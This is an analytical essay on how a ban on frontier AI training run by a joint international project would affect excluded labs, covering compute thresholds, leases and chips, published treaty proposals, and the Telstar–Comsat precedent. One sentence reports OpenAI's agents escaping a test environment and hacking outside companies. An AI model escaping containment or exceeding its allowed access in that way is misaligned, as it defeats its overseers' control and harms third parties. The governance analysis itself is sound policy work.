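# Winding down frontier training at AI labs excluded from a joint international project

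## What a ban on frontier training would stop

Developers create general-purpose AI by training it. Software running on thousands of specialized chips adjusts a model using vast amounts of data until the model can write, program and reason. Under several proposals, only a joint project, an international body run by several governments, could carry out or authorize frontier training, which means training a general-purpose model with more computation than a set legal threshold. No one else could get the license required for such training. An AI company that is neither part of the joint project nor under contract to it would become an excluded lab.

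As of December 2026, neither the joint project nor the ban exists. How much an excluded lab would have to shut down depends mostly on what counts as training and where the threshold is set. Contracts the lab signed long before would determine who pays for the closure.

### Pretraining, post-training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. One such run can occupy a large computing cluster for months. In post-training, the developer then trains the model on worked examples, human judgments of its answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a test. This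 turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Inference, the service customers pay for, means running the finished model to answer requests, and it does not change the parameters.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with decimals. For a standard model a short formula comes close enough:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

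The six has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out how to change that parameter costs about twice as much, so four more. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and about 167 trillion training tokens (1.67 × 10^14):

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^14 ≈ 10^27 FLOP

(Many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters. For those, the formula needs the number in use, which can be far below the advertised total.)

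AI computing capacity is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP.

Inference needs only the two operations per parameter and token, since it doesn't update the parameters. But the line between inference and training is blurry. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts a task many times and the software rewards the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts is inference done for the purpose of training, so whoever drafts a ban has to decide whether it counts as training. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a related loophole in which a lab could have an outside company generate training data or attempts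 and send back the graded results, or could train on its own customers' logs. The group proposes that labs agree to do neither.

### What the ban forbids, and where the line falls

The ban forbids only training a general-purpose model past the threshold without a license. An excluded lab could keep selling its existing models and train smaller general-purpose ones. It could also build narrow systems, such as those for forecasting weather or predicting protein structures, because the definition of frontier training covers only general-purpose models.

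A training ban of the kind considered here is looser than some of the domestic measures now under discussion, because it lets a lab decide how to use its chips below the training threshold. The simplest option from the AI Futures Project is a temporary pause in which companies may use their computing capacity only for inference for outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Even safety research would stop, because a regulator would struggle to tell it from research that makes models more capable. The group therefore also offers a milder option, which requires at least 70 percent of capacity to go to outside customers and perhaps 25 percent to safety research with published results and mostly published code, and leaves the remainder for everything else.

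The effect of a ban depends mostly on its compute threshold. The cluster that needs 290 days for 10^27 FLOP reaches 10^26 in 29 days, 10^25 in about three days, and 10^24 in seven hours. A threshold of 10^27 would stop roughly one training run a year at a lab of that size, and its researchers could continue most of their work between those runs. If the threshold were 10^24, the ban would also cover the medium-sized runs that researchers use to test an idea before trying it in a large one, and much of the research staff would have little lawful work left. Published drafts set different thresholds, so "a ban on frontier training" can refer to several quite different policies.

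How regulators add up the FLOP matters nearly as much. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a lab already sells a model that took 10^27 to train. If each run counts separately, the lab may post-train the model repeatedly, using just under 10^26 each time. If all the compute ever used to train the model counts, any further training is illegal, including a small run to stop the model from helping with a newly discovered misuse. The lab could then only filter requests and answers, or withdraw the model. A workable rule would probably need to allow repairs, which would give labs an incentive to describe improvements as repairs.

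A rule that covered only pretraining would achieve little. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports a small example from late 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights (the files that hold the parameters) and improve the model's alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of a six-week delay if all other research continued. In the median case, dangerous capabilities arrived two to three days later. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low, and nobody can yet check the model behind it. A small effect is plausible, though, because the researchers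 and the rest of the chips keep working.

Even under a ban on all training, an excluded lab could keep improving its products by combining existing models with each other and with other software and hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objected to rules aimed at individual models on the ground that powerful systems are now built this way.

### What an excluded lab holds when the ban arrives

On the day of the ban, the lab has much more than models. The table lists its main holdings and shows who would bear the loss on each if there were no special terms or compensation.

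| Holding | Effect of the ban | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished training run | The run stops; a saved copy of the half-trained model remains | The lab, unless the state lets it finish or the joint project buys the copy |
| Chips the lab owns | They can still do inference and smaller runs, probably for less money | The lab, then any lender with a claim on the chips |
| Chips the lab rents | The need shrinks while the bill stays the same | The lab until its contract ends or its money runs out, then the cloud provider |
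| Data-center leases | The space may be too large or in the wrong place | The lab as tenant, then the landlord |
| Power contracts | The site draws less electricity than planned | The lab, then the power supplier and possibly its other customers |
| Debts | Payments fall due as before while expected income drops | Shareholders first, then lenders |
| Customer contracts | Service continues, but better models stop arriving | The lab through lost renewals, and customers who had planned on improvements |
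| Staff | Some jobs end and company shares lose value | Employees |

Most rows name a second party that would be affected, and for chips, space and power, the timing depends on the contract. Many long-term supply contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that the buyer owes the price whether or not it uses what it bought. This protects a cloud provider for as long as the lab can pay. A lab that had counted on future models to cover its bills may be unable to pay, and the provider would then get its chips back just as other excluded labs are giving up theirs. A provider with many tenants might find new ones, but one that built a remote site for a single lab would have a harder time.

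The state is not in the table because its only automatic loss is tax revenue. It bears a share of the other losses if it chooses to compensate owners or a court orders it to. Foreign investors may also be able to seek compensation through investor-state arbitration, in which they sue a government under a treaty before a private tribunal.

The excluded labs' loss on their chips is hard to predict because two effects work in opposite directions. If all the labs move their training chips to inference at once, the price of inference should fall. But their existing models would go out of date more slowly, since no rival outside the joint project could train a much larger one. That advantage would last only until the project starts selling its own models to the public, so its sales policy might matter as much to an excluded lab as the ban.

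Employees have less protection than most creditors because part of their pay is in company shares. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's plans, gave the price as $98.85 on November 30, up about 8 percent that morning. The company had first sold the shares at $83, and the price had dipped below that only the week before. The rise came on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay and proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development, so investors evidently did not see a modest slowdown as a threat. A law against the company's next generation of models would be far more serious, and an employee could lose both their job and a large part of their savings.

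### The position in December 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. These are some of the tools that a training ban would need, though the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). By the next day the statement had more than 1,200 signatures, including those of senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The timing helped them, because a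 week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside tests for models above a compute threshold and a government power to block their deployment, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. By the end of November, he wanted the government to be able to block training too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would extend the power to "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process (quoted in Lifland). The government could use this power to stop a particular run for cause, whereas a training ban would stop every excluded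 lab's runs above the line, however careful the lab.

Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe development is possible. A week later, he said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. This condition brings him closer to the advocates of a joint project than his essay suggests, although a freeze that binds everyone differs from a monopoly for one body. Lifland, by contrast, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal, because making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

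*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would give the government power over dangerous models. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would let a developer train an advanced model but require approval before its release. A training ban would instead let an excluded lab keep selling its existing models but stop it from training a successor.

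The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to controlling training itself. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, so the clause could in principle support a cap on training runs. Most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues note, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt almost immediately. One of the draft's sponsors describes this authority as targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act of July, would require developers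 of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. None of these bills is law, and none would reserve frontier training for a single body.

Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). The most prominent critic is David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. In September Sacks asked why AI companies should need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He also described the alarm over AI as a political ploy for the major players and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new push for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David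 Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The employees' statement answers the question about permission by explaining that a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading lab can manage a short delay by itself, though Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The suspicion that the major companies stand to gain is harder to dismiss. Economists call it regulatory capture when established companies shape rules to their own advantage. The danger would be greater with a joint project than with anything now before Congress, because the law itself would separate the companies with a contract from those without one, and the companies best placed to advise on its design would be hoping for a contract.

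## Published proposals for a single international project

Researchers have published designs for a joint international project since 2023. They write at length about details of the project itself, such as who votes in it, where its data centers are and how to keep spies out, but much less about the companies it would exclude.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single high-security institution to develop advanced AI, with a worldwide moratorium on its development by anyone else. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for "Intelsat for AGI", named after the consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. The United States would hold 52 percent of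 the project, which would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies.

The other two proposals have no joint project, but each covers something the first three leave out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt for everyone, perhaps for decades. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has the most detailed hardware rules of the five. *Open Global Investment as a Governance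 Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) instead proposes leaving development to companies, selling their shares to investors around the world, and making it hard for any government to seize the companies.

### Who could still train a large model

Under MAGIC, member states would forbid training runs above a set size (a footnote gives 10^24 FLOP as a possible limit) outside the institution. Governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. But a lab with its own data center has no cloud provider to stop it, and the paper expressly leaves aside legislation and enforcement rules. MAGIC would not restrict narrow systems.

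The limit would also fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that pace, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years, and to about 4 × 10^21 after five, to hold ability constant. An excluded lab that had rebuilt its business around smaller models would have to keep making them smaller.

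Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher, and its note describes the rule in three different ways. In the summary, member countries ban all frontier training outside the project. In a later passage, they stop training frontier models "for AI R&D" outside it. The draft treaty allows a run above the limit if the project approves it and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The first version would end an excluded lab's frontier business. Under the treaty wording, the lab could apply to the project, its competitor, for permission.

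The MIRI agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP for everyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a lab would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only methods from an approved list, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach that limit in about 42 minutes.

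That separate limit would tightly restrict repairs. A lab could still fix a dangerous flaw in a model it sells, but two governments would have to approve any fix that used more than 10^22 FLOP, which the same cluster could perform in about four minutes. The limit applies to each run, so the inspectors would also have to track the total compute used across runs.

Bostrom's model normally allows several companies to train, but in one variant the United States makes it illegal to run an AGI project without a license and licenses only one company. Everyone else is then banned from training, and the licensed private company takes the place of the joint project.

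### What happens to the chips

Belfield would not ban private training. The governments in the partnership would commit early to buying the next generation of AI chips and train a first model on them. If that went well, manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps only to the project, for a specified period. Once the project had trained a model on the chips, it could pass them on to licensed companies and public agencies in the participating countries.

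An outside lab would receive no order to stop. It would keep everything it owned and could train whatever its older chips allowed. Its owners would still lose out, though the loss might be hard to date, because each time the project moved to a new generation of chips, its used ones would reach the market and lower the resale value of those the outside labs still held. The approach would also hold outside labs back only while the largest models need enormous numbers of new chips. Belfield assumes they will, and estimates that a training run of 10^29 FLOP, possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents. If algorithms improved quickly enough, a lab with a large stock of old chips could stay close to the frontier.

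Under Forethought's plan, a lab's access to frontier chips would depend largely on where it is based. The draft treaty lists the ability to buy these chips (H100s or better) as a benefit for member countries. Non-members that respect the training limit get a share of the profits and may buy access to some of the project's models, but the treaty does not guarantee them chips. Countries that break the rules lose all AI-related trade.

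The MIRI agreement would let owners keep their chips but take away much of their control over them. It covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities open to inspection. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger center and use it remotely, as cloud customers do.

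The owner could then run existing models for customers. To prevent the training of new models, the treaty's technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs far more traffic between them than inference does. It could also slow the chips themselves. If inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, the chips would have to be switched off.

Selling would be possible but slower. The owner's government would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval, with a presumption of approval for sales between member countries and of denial for all others. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty body certified its destruction. A country that withdrew from the treaty would have to send its clusters to a place abroad that the governing council approves, or permanently disable them. A private owner could therefore lose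 all its clusters because its government decided to leave.

Other parts of the agreement would support the value of existing chips. The council could cap the number of new chips made each year, and the treaty would restrict research into better designs, so existing chips would stay scarce and go out of date more slowly. That might make up for part of the lost training income for an owner with plenty of inference customers, but it would not help an owner whose chips had to stay off.

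### Owners, contracts and staff

The table compares the proposals on the points that matter most to those outside the project. "No terms" means neither the project plan nor the treaty text covers that point.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Allied partnership | MIRI agreement | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10^24 FLOP suggested | 10^27 FLOP; more with approval | None | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for existing models | None, or a license for one company |
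| Chips | Cloud providers block large runs | Member countries may buy frontier chips | Newest go to the project first | Owners keep them, under inspection | Owners keep them; rivals may be refused new ones |
| Existing contracts | No terms | No terms | No terms | No terms | No terms |
| Compensation | No terms | No terms; shares on sale | No terms | No article; commentary mentions US law on takings | Chosen company may buy its rivals |
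| Staff | Project recruits worldwide; no similar work after leaving | No terms | Project jobs may need strict vetting | Limits on research; checks on employment | Stay with their companies |
| Duration | No end date | Interim terms until 2045 at the latest | Priority for chips for a set period | Unlimited; a country may leave with 12 months' notice | No fixed term |

None of the five proposals has a fund, a formula or a claims procedure for the owners of an excluded lab. The commentary on the MIRI agreement comes closest, suggesting that the United States might centralize chips under the Takings Clause of its constitution, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays compensation. But under the agreement, most large owners would keep their chips and lose only the right to use them for large training runs. Whether a government must pay for that is a harder legal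 question, and the commentary does not address it.

Belfield writes that nationalizing the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and that taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. A partnership in which the companies can make a profit avoids both problems. Belfield adds that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that much of this value rests on their prospects in AI. No US government would want to bring the whole market down. This is a good argument for including companies in the project, and it applies equally to any large company the project leaves out.

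Forethought's proposal would let countries and companies that are not founding members buy 23 percent of the project in stages, though only countries would vote. An excluded lab could use such a stake as a hedge, since the stake would earn more if the project succeeded. But the lab would have to pay for the shares just as it lost its expected income, and a lab with large take-or-pay bills might not have the money.

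The owners of an excluded lab might be paid only in Bostrom's single-company variant. The chosen company could buy its competitors, and the government could agree to waive antitrust rules that might forbid this. Bostrom expects the chosen company to raise money cheaply, partly because its competitors would face official obstacles such as restricted access to chips. Those obstacles would also make the competitors worth less to other buyers, so their owners would probably get a low price.

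The protections against expropriation in this model are more elaborate, but they cover investors in the companies allowed to continue. They include public pledges not to nationalize, treaty guarantees for foreign shareholders, and data centers in several countries. In one scheme, several countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centers run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed messages. If a government seized the company, the data centers might stop working.

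Bostrom argues that AI companies would prefer this arrangement to a joint project, because contract work is less attractive than running their own programs. Company law also already exists, whereas a treaty organization could take years to set up. The main weakness, which Bostrom concedes, is that other countries such as China might be more willing to close their own projects for a body run by governments than for an American corporation. A design that treats American shareholders well could therefore fail to stop the labs that most worry the US government.

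Existing contracts are the largest omission. None of the proposals would release an excluded lab from its commitments or require its suppliers to renegotiate. Forethought suggests that governments could redirect energy supplies to the project. If a government took electricity that a lab had agreed to buy, the lab might not have to pay for it, or it might have to keep paying rent on a building without enough power, depending on the wording of each contract.

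The proposals differ on how soon the project would compete with the outside labs for customers. MAGIC would start with narrow scientific systems and turn to general-purpose ones only after showing that its methods were safe, which might take years. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and its project would sell access to some of the results. Belfield suggests that the project could also give its models to licensed companies, which would adapt them and sell access in their own countries. This might be the best business open to an excluded lab that could get a license.

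Researchers at an excluded lab could apply to the project, but the proposals promise them neither a job nor severance pay. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose that MAGIC hire talented people from around the world. Under the original plan for MAGIC, however, anyone who joined would sign a non-compete clause against similar AI work after leaving, so a researcher could not easily return to a former employer if the ban ended. Belfield expects security requirements to be another barrier. Many government facilities require citizenship and intrusive background checks, which could shut out many of the foreign researchers at American labs. The MIRI agreement would also restrict some research wherever it took place.

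### How long the ban would last

An owner of idle training equipment can sell it, convert it to other work, or switch it off and keep it ready. The best choice depends on when the owner expects to train again. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared ways to end a limit on training and found that none of the major arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed specifies conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out when development could safely resume. If governments could not agree on the organization's conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far.

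A simple example with invented figures shows what a five-year term would mean for an owner. Suppose a cluster is worth $1 billion to a lab that may train with it, and a buyer who wants it for inference offers $500 million today. Mothballing it costs $50 million a year, and better chips reduce its training value by 30 percent a year. If the ban ends after T years, the lab that waited has, in millions of dollars:

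1,000 × 0.7^T − 50 × T

That comes to 650 after one year and 390 after two. After five years it is −82, because the upkeep has cost more than the cluster is still worth. Waiting beats selling only if the ban ends within about a year and a half. If chips lost only 10 percent of their value a year, as they might under a treaty that also held back chip design, the limit would be about three and a half years. Finke's five-year term is too long for mothballing to beat selling in either case.

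Converting a training cluster to inference suits an owner who cannot tell how long the ban will last, because the cluster earns money every year and the owner still has it if training becomes legal again. Conversion works best if the changes are easy to undo, so slowing the connections between chips would make it less attractive. Buildings and grid connections outlast chips, so some owners might sell the chips and keep the site.

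Most of the proposals give an excluded lab little reason to wait. MAGIC has no end date. Forethought's interim terms would run until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, and the permanent terms that followed might keep the monopoly. Finke considers an agreement that relaxes its limits once a global project exists, but assumes that everyone outside the project would remain restricted. The MIRI agreement lists a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions, so a lab that kept its cluster idle through the halt could be excluded when the halt ended.

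A short ban would cost owners less but would be harder to enforce. Finke warns that developers who expected a limit to expire would use the remaining time to prepare for a restart, and that governments might then have to restrict those preparations too. Companies would also work to meet the official conditions for ending the ban, whether or not the danger had passed. If governments want the outside labs to dismantle their training capacity, they have to convince owners that the ban will last, but the owners could then claim much more compensation.

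## Telstar and the satellite monopoly of 1962

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought used as its model, took over a field previously led by a private company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran much of the US telephone system. On July 10, 1962, NASA launched AT&T's satellite Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic the same night. Seven weeks later, President Kennedy signed a law that gave the American share of international satellite service to a new company, Comsat, which began managing Intelsat in 1964. AT&T received no payment for its loss, but the change did it little financial harm, mainly because it kept the telephone business.

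### What AT&T had spent and planned

John Pierce, an engineer at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, compared possible designs for a communications satellite in a 1954 talk and estimated that a system might be worth a billion dollars. In September 1960 AT&T asked NASA to launch satellites for a transatlantic trial and offered to pay for everything except the foreign ground stations. NASA's head replied that the offer raised questions of national policy, then announced two weeks later that private industry would be free to develop the field, according to historian David Whalen's *The Rise and Fall of COMSAT*.

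In October 1960, AT&T submitted its satellite plans to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. AT&T estimated that 50 satellites would cost $100 million and ground stations another $70 million, while a system with 30 satellites would cost $82 million in all (Science News' *Science Past from the issue of October 22, 1960*).

AT&T had money, engineers and foreign partners, but no rockets. NASA did not agree to launch Telstar until July 1961, and its terms were stiff. According to Pierce (1990), in *Telstar, A History*, AT&T had to pay $3.5 million per launch and give NASA a worldwide license to every satellite invention made during the work, including the right to license them to anyone else. The agreement ended AT&T's exclusive control of those inventions a year before the company lost the market.

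According to Flynn (2021), AT&T had invested more than $50 million by launch, and about 400 people at Bell Labs had worked on Telstar. The investment was almost a third of the estimated cost of the whole 50-satellite system, but much of it went into learning how to build one. Bell Labs wanted the simplest experiment that would answer the critical questions and left designing a commercial system for later (*The Telstar Experiment*). When Congress acted, AT&T owned a handful of experimental satellites and a large ground station at Andover, Maine.

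### The argument in Congress

The FCC at first took AT&T's side. Asher Ende, a former FCC official, said in the COMSAT History oral-history collection that the commission saw satellites as one more way to carry messages. It wanted the companies already licensed to provide telephone and telegraph service to pay for the satellites and run them.

James Dingman of AT&T argued the same in March 1962, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Communications Satellites* (1962). He said that someone calling Rome from Seattle would not care whether the call crossed the ocean by radio, cable or satellite, and that a satellite link was useless without a telephone network at each end. AT&T already shared ownership of undersea cables with foreign telephone authorities, whose consent any satellite system would need. Dingman therefore wanted only carriers to own the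 new satellite corporation, and the carriers themselves to own the American ground stations. He also warned that too much government supervision might smother initiative. ITT, a smaller carrier, told the committee that it would invest about $5.8 million in a company owned by carriers but nothing in the one the Kennedy administration proposed, where it would be an ordinary investor with no part in running the system.

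The administration saw AT&T's strengths as a problem. NASA reasoned that because AT&T was the only international telephone carrier and could spend heavily, commercial use of satellites would probably mean use by AT&T (quoted in *Telstar*, an article on Space.com). Officials expected the company to drive out competitors such as Hughes Aircraft, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's space council, objected that leaving the research to one company would create an unregulated private monopoly (COMSAT History).

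The United States also had a foreign-policy motive: it wanted to win over developing countries, and officials believed an AT&T system would serve only rich ones (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025)). Dingman had told the House committee that satellites were uniquely suited to reaching developing regions. But Telstar's design required at least three large tracking antennas at each ground station, which few poor countries could have afforded.

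Another group, led by Senators Estes Kefauver and Wayne Morse, wanted the government to own the system (Television Digest, 1962). They held up the bill with a filibuster, an extended debate meant to prevent a vote. Kefauver's aide recalled in COMSAT History's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985) that the main issue was antitrust. About twenty senators also claimed that public money had paid for the technology, according to AT&T's chairman, Frederick Kappel, who denied it in a 1965 interview for the JFK Library. He said that everything inside the satellite had come from AT&T's own microwave network.

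The evidence favors Kappel on the satellites. Whalen found in *The Origins of Satellite Communications, 1945-1965* that AT&T and Hughes developed most of the technology privately. But the rockets were converted ballistic missiles, and Pierce acknowledged that Telstar could not have flown without NASA and the missile programs. The public had a reasonable claim to some of the benefits, though it's less clear that this justified public ownership of the satellites.

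### A right to buy shares

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat as a private, for-profit corporation and reserved half its shares for carriers. The carriers would elect six of its 15 directors, the other shareholders would elect six, and the President would appoint three. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates.

When Comsat sold its first shares in 1964, AT&T bought 2,895,750 of them at $20 each. It paid about $58 million for 29 percent of the company, two-thirds of what it had bid (Time). The voting limit held AT&T to three board seats. It could otherwise have had four, because it held 58 percent of the carriers' shares and the Act let shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates.

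Congress also made the investment riskier than most of AT&T's others. A regulated telephone company could set its charges high enough to earn an approved return on its rate base, the assets that regulators agreed to count. The Act excluded Comsat's voting shares from the rate base, so AT&T could not raise telephone charges to earn a return on them. The FCC could also make one carrier sell some of its Comsat shares to another at a fair price.

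The Act's financing provisions include no payment for Telstar, and AT&T got no discount on its Comsat shares. Comsat raised $200 million, half of it from carriers, so the public must also have paid about $20 a share. AT&T did receive a large allotment in an oversubscribed offering. The share price would have had to rise by about $17, to $37, for AT&T's gain to cover the $50 million it had already spent, and a fall would have added to its losses.

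Kappel called the choice of a private corporation "a very agreeable decision to us" and said AT&T had offered to buy up to $80 million of stock in case other carriers held back. But he thought the compromises made to end the filibuster had left Comsat confused about what its business was.

The arrangement ended when AT&T and Comsat began to compete inside the United States, where the Act had not given Comsat a monopoly. In December 1972 the FCC allowed AT&T to lease domestic satellites from Comsat, on conditions described in Comsat's newsletter, COMSAT (1973). AT&T had to replace its three directors on Comsat's board with people who had no ties to AT&T. To sell satellite services in competition with others, it also had to give up its 29 percent of Comsat within three years of starting to use the satellites. The FCC said that Congress's reasons for encouraging AT&T to own part of Comsat no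 longer applied, and that competitors needed to deal with each other at arm's length. The first of the leased satellites was launched in early 1976, so the deadline for selling would have been around 1979.

A lab that accepted shares in a joint project might face the same choice if it later wanted to compete with the project. Settling the terms of a forced sale at the start would help.

### Comsat, Intelsat and the end of AT&T's program

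The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat on August 20, 1964. Members' votes were based on their expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed votes from other members, usually another 12.5 percent, so the United States could block any decision but could not make important ones alone. Comsat represented the United States and managed the system.

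Comsat, which had displaced AT&T, lost its own central role within 15 years. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and transferred management to Intelsat itself by 1979, as Forethought recounts. Anyone paid in shares of such a body takes on the risk that its member governments will renegotiate.

AT&T's satellite work ended gradually after the Act passed. Radiation damaged Telstar, which stopped working for good in February 1963. AT&T still had a Satellite Communications Laboratory that month, and its director told senators that the radiation had been up to 100 times greater than expected (Broadcasting's *Silent Voices Explained* (1963)). Telstar 2 followed in May (SpaceNews). AT&T and the electronics company RCA then offered Comsat a new satellite combining the best of both companies' designs, but Comsat chose one from Hughes (Whalen's *Communications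 Satellites*, a history written for NASA). This offer is hard to reconcile with Kappel's claim in 1965 that AT&T had never intended to make satellites beyond the first experimental ones.

Pierce wrote that the Act "legislated me out of satellite work abruptly and finally" and that this made him feel awful. Bell Labs had plenty of other research, including an undersea cable for 720 calls at a time, so engineers who left satellites did not have to leave the company. Comsat leased the ground station's antenna at Andover as its first antenna (*Live via Satellite*).

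The business AT&T lost may also have been worth less than it looked. Telstar's orbit was fairly low, so it was in view of both continents for only a short time on each pass, and continuous service would have needed dozens of satellites. Hughes proposed satellites about 22,300 miles up, where each would stay above the same spot on the earth and three could cover most of the world.

Weeks after the Act passed, Hughes gave Congress a cost comparison, printed in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Commercial Communications Satellites* (1962). It assumed that half of all launches would fail and that satellites would last two years:

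| Yearly equipment cost | Telstar-type system | Hughes system |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and launches | $88 million | $30 million |
| 20 ground stations | $12 million | $1 million |
| Total | $100 million | $31 million |

Hughes was selling the cheaper design and left out operating and financing costs, so its exact figures are somewhat suspect. Comsat's choice suggests that Hughes was right about which design was cheaper. Pierce admitted that he had dismissed the idea when Hughes's engineer Harold Rosen explained it to him in 1960. AT&T might have changed its mind in time, but if it had rushed to build its own system, a rival's three satellites could have made its 50 obsolete.

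### How far the comparison holds for an AI lab

AT&T could afford to lose. In 1974, when the government sued to make it sell its manufacturing arm, it had assets of more than $67 billion (NZPA-Reuter's *A.T. and T. told to sell*). Telstar and the Comsat shares together had cost about $108 million, less than a fifth of 1 percent of that. If a joint project excluded Google, its advertising business would put it in a somewhat similar position, unlike a lab that earns nearly all its money from AI models.

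Comsat also needed AT&T. Comsat's satellites could only connect telephone networks that other companies owned, and Congress required Comsat to serve all authorized carriers on fair and equal terms. AT&T asked for 100 circuits on Comsat's first satellite, Early Bird, and got 61. Whalen writes that Early Bird had almost ten times the capacity of the undersea cables at nearly a tenth of the price. The new monopoly therefore gave AT&T a better product to sell to its customers.

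A joint AI project would not depend on the excluded labs in this way, since it could sell its models directly to the public. Belfield's idea of letting licensed companies sell the project's models would create a similar relationship, as long as every lab had a right to access on equal terms. For a lab short of cash, that right might be worth more than an option to buy shares, because the lab could pay for access as revenue came in from its own customers.

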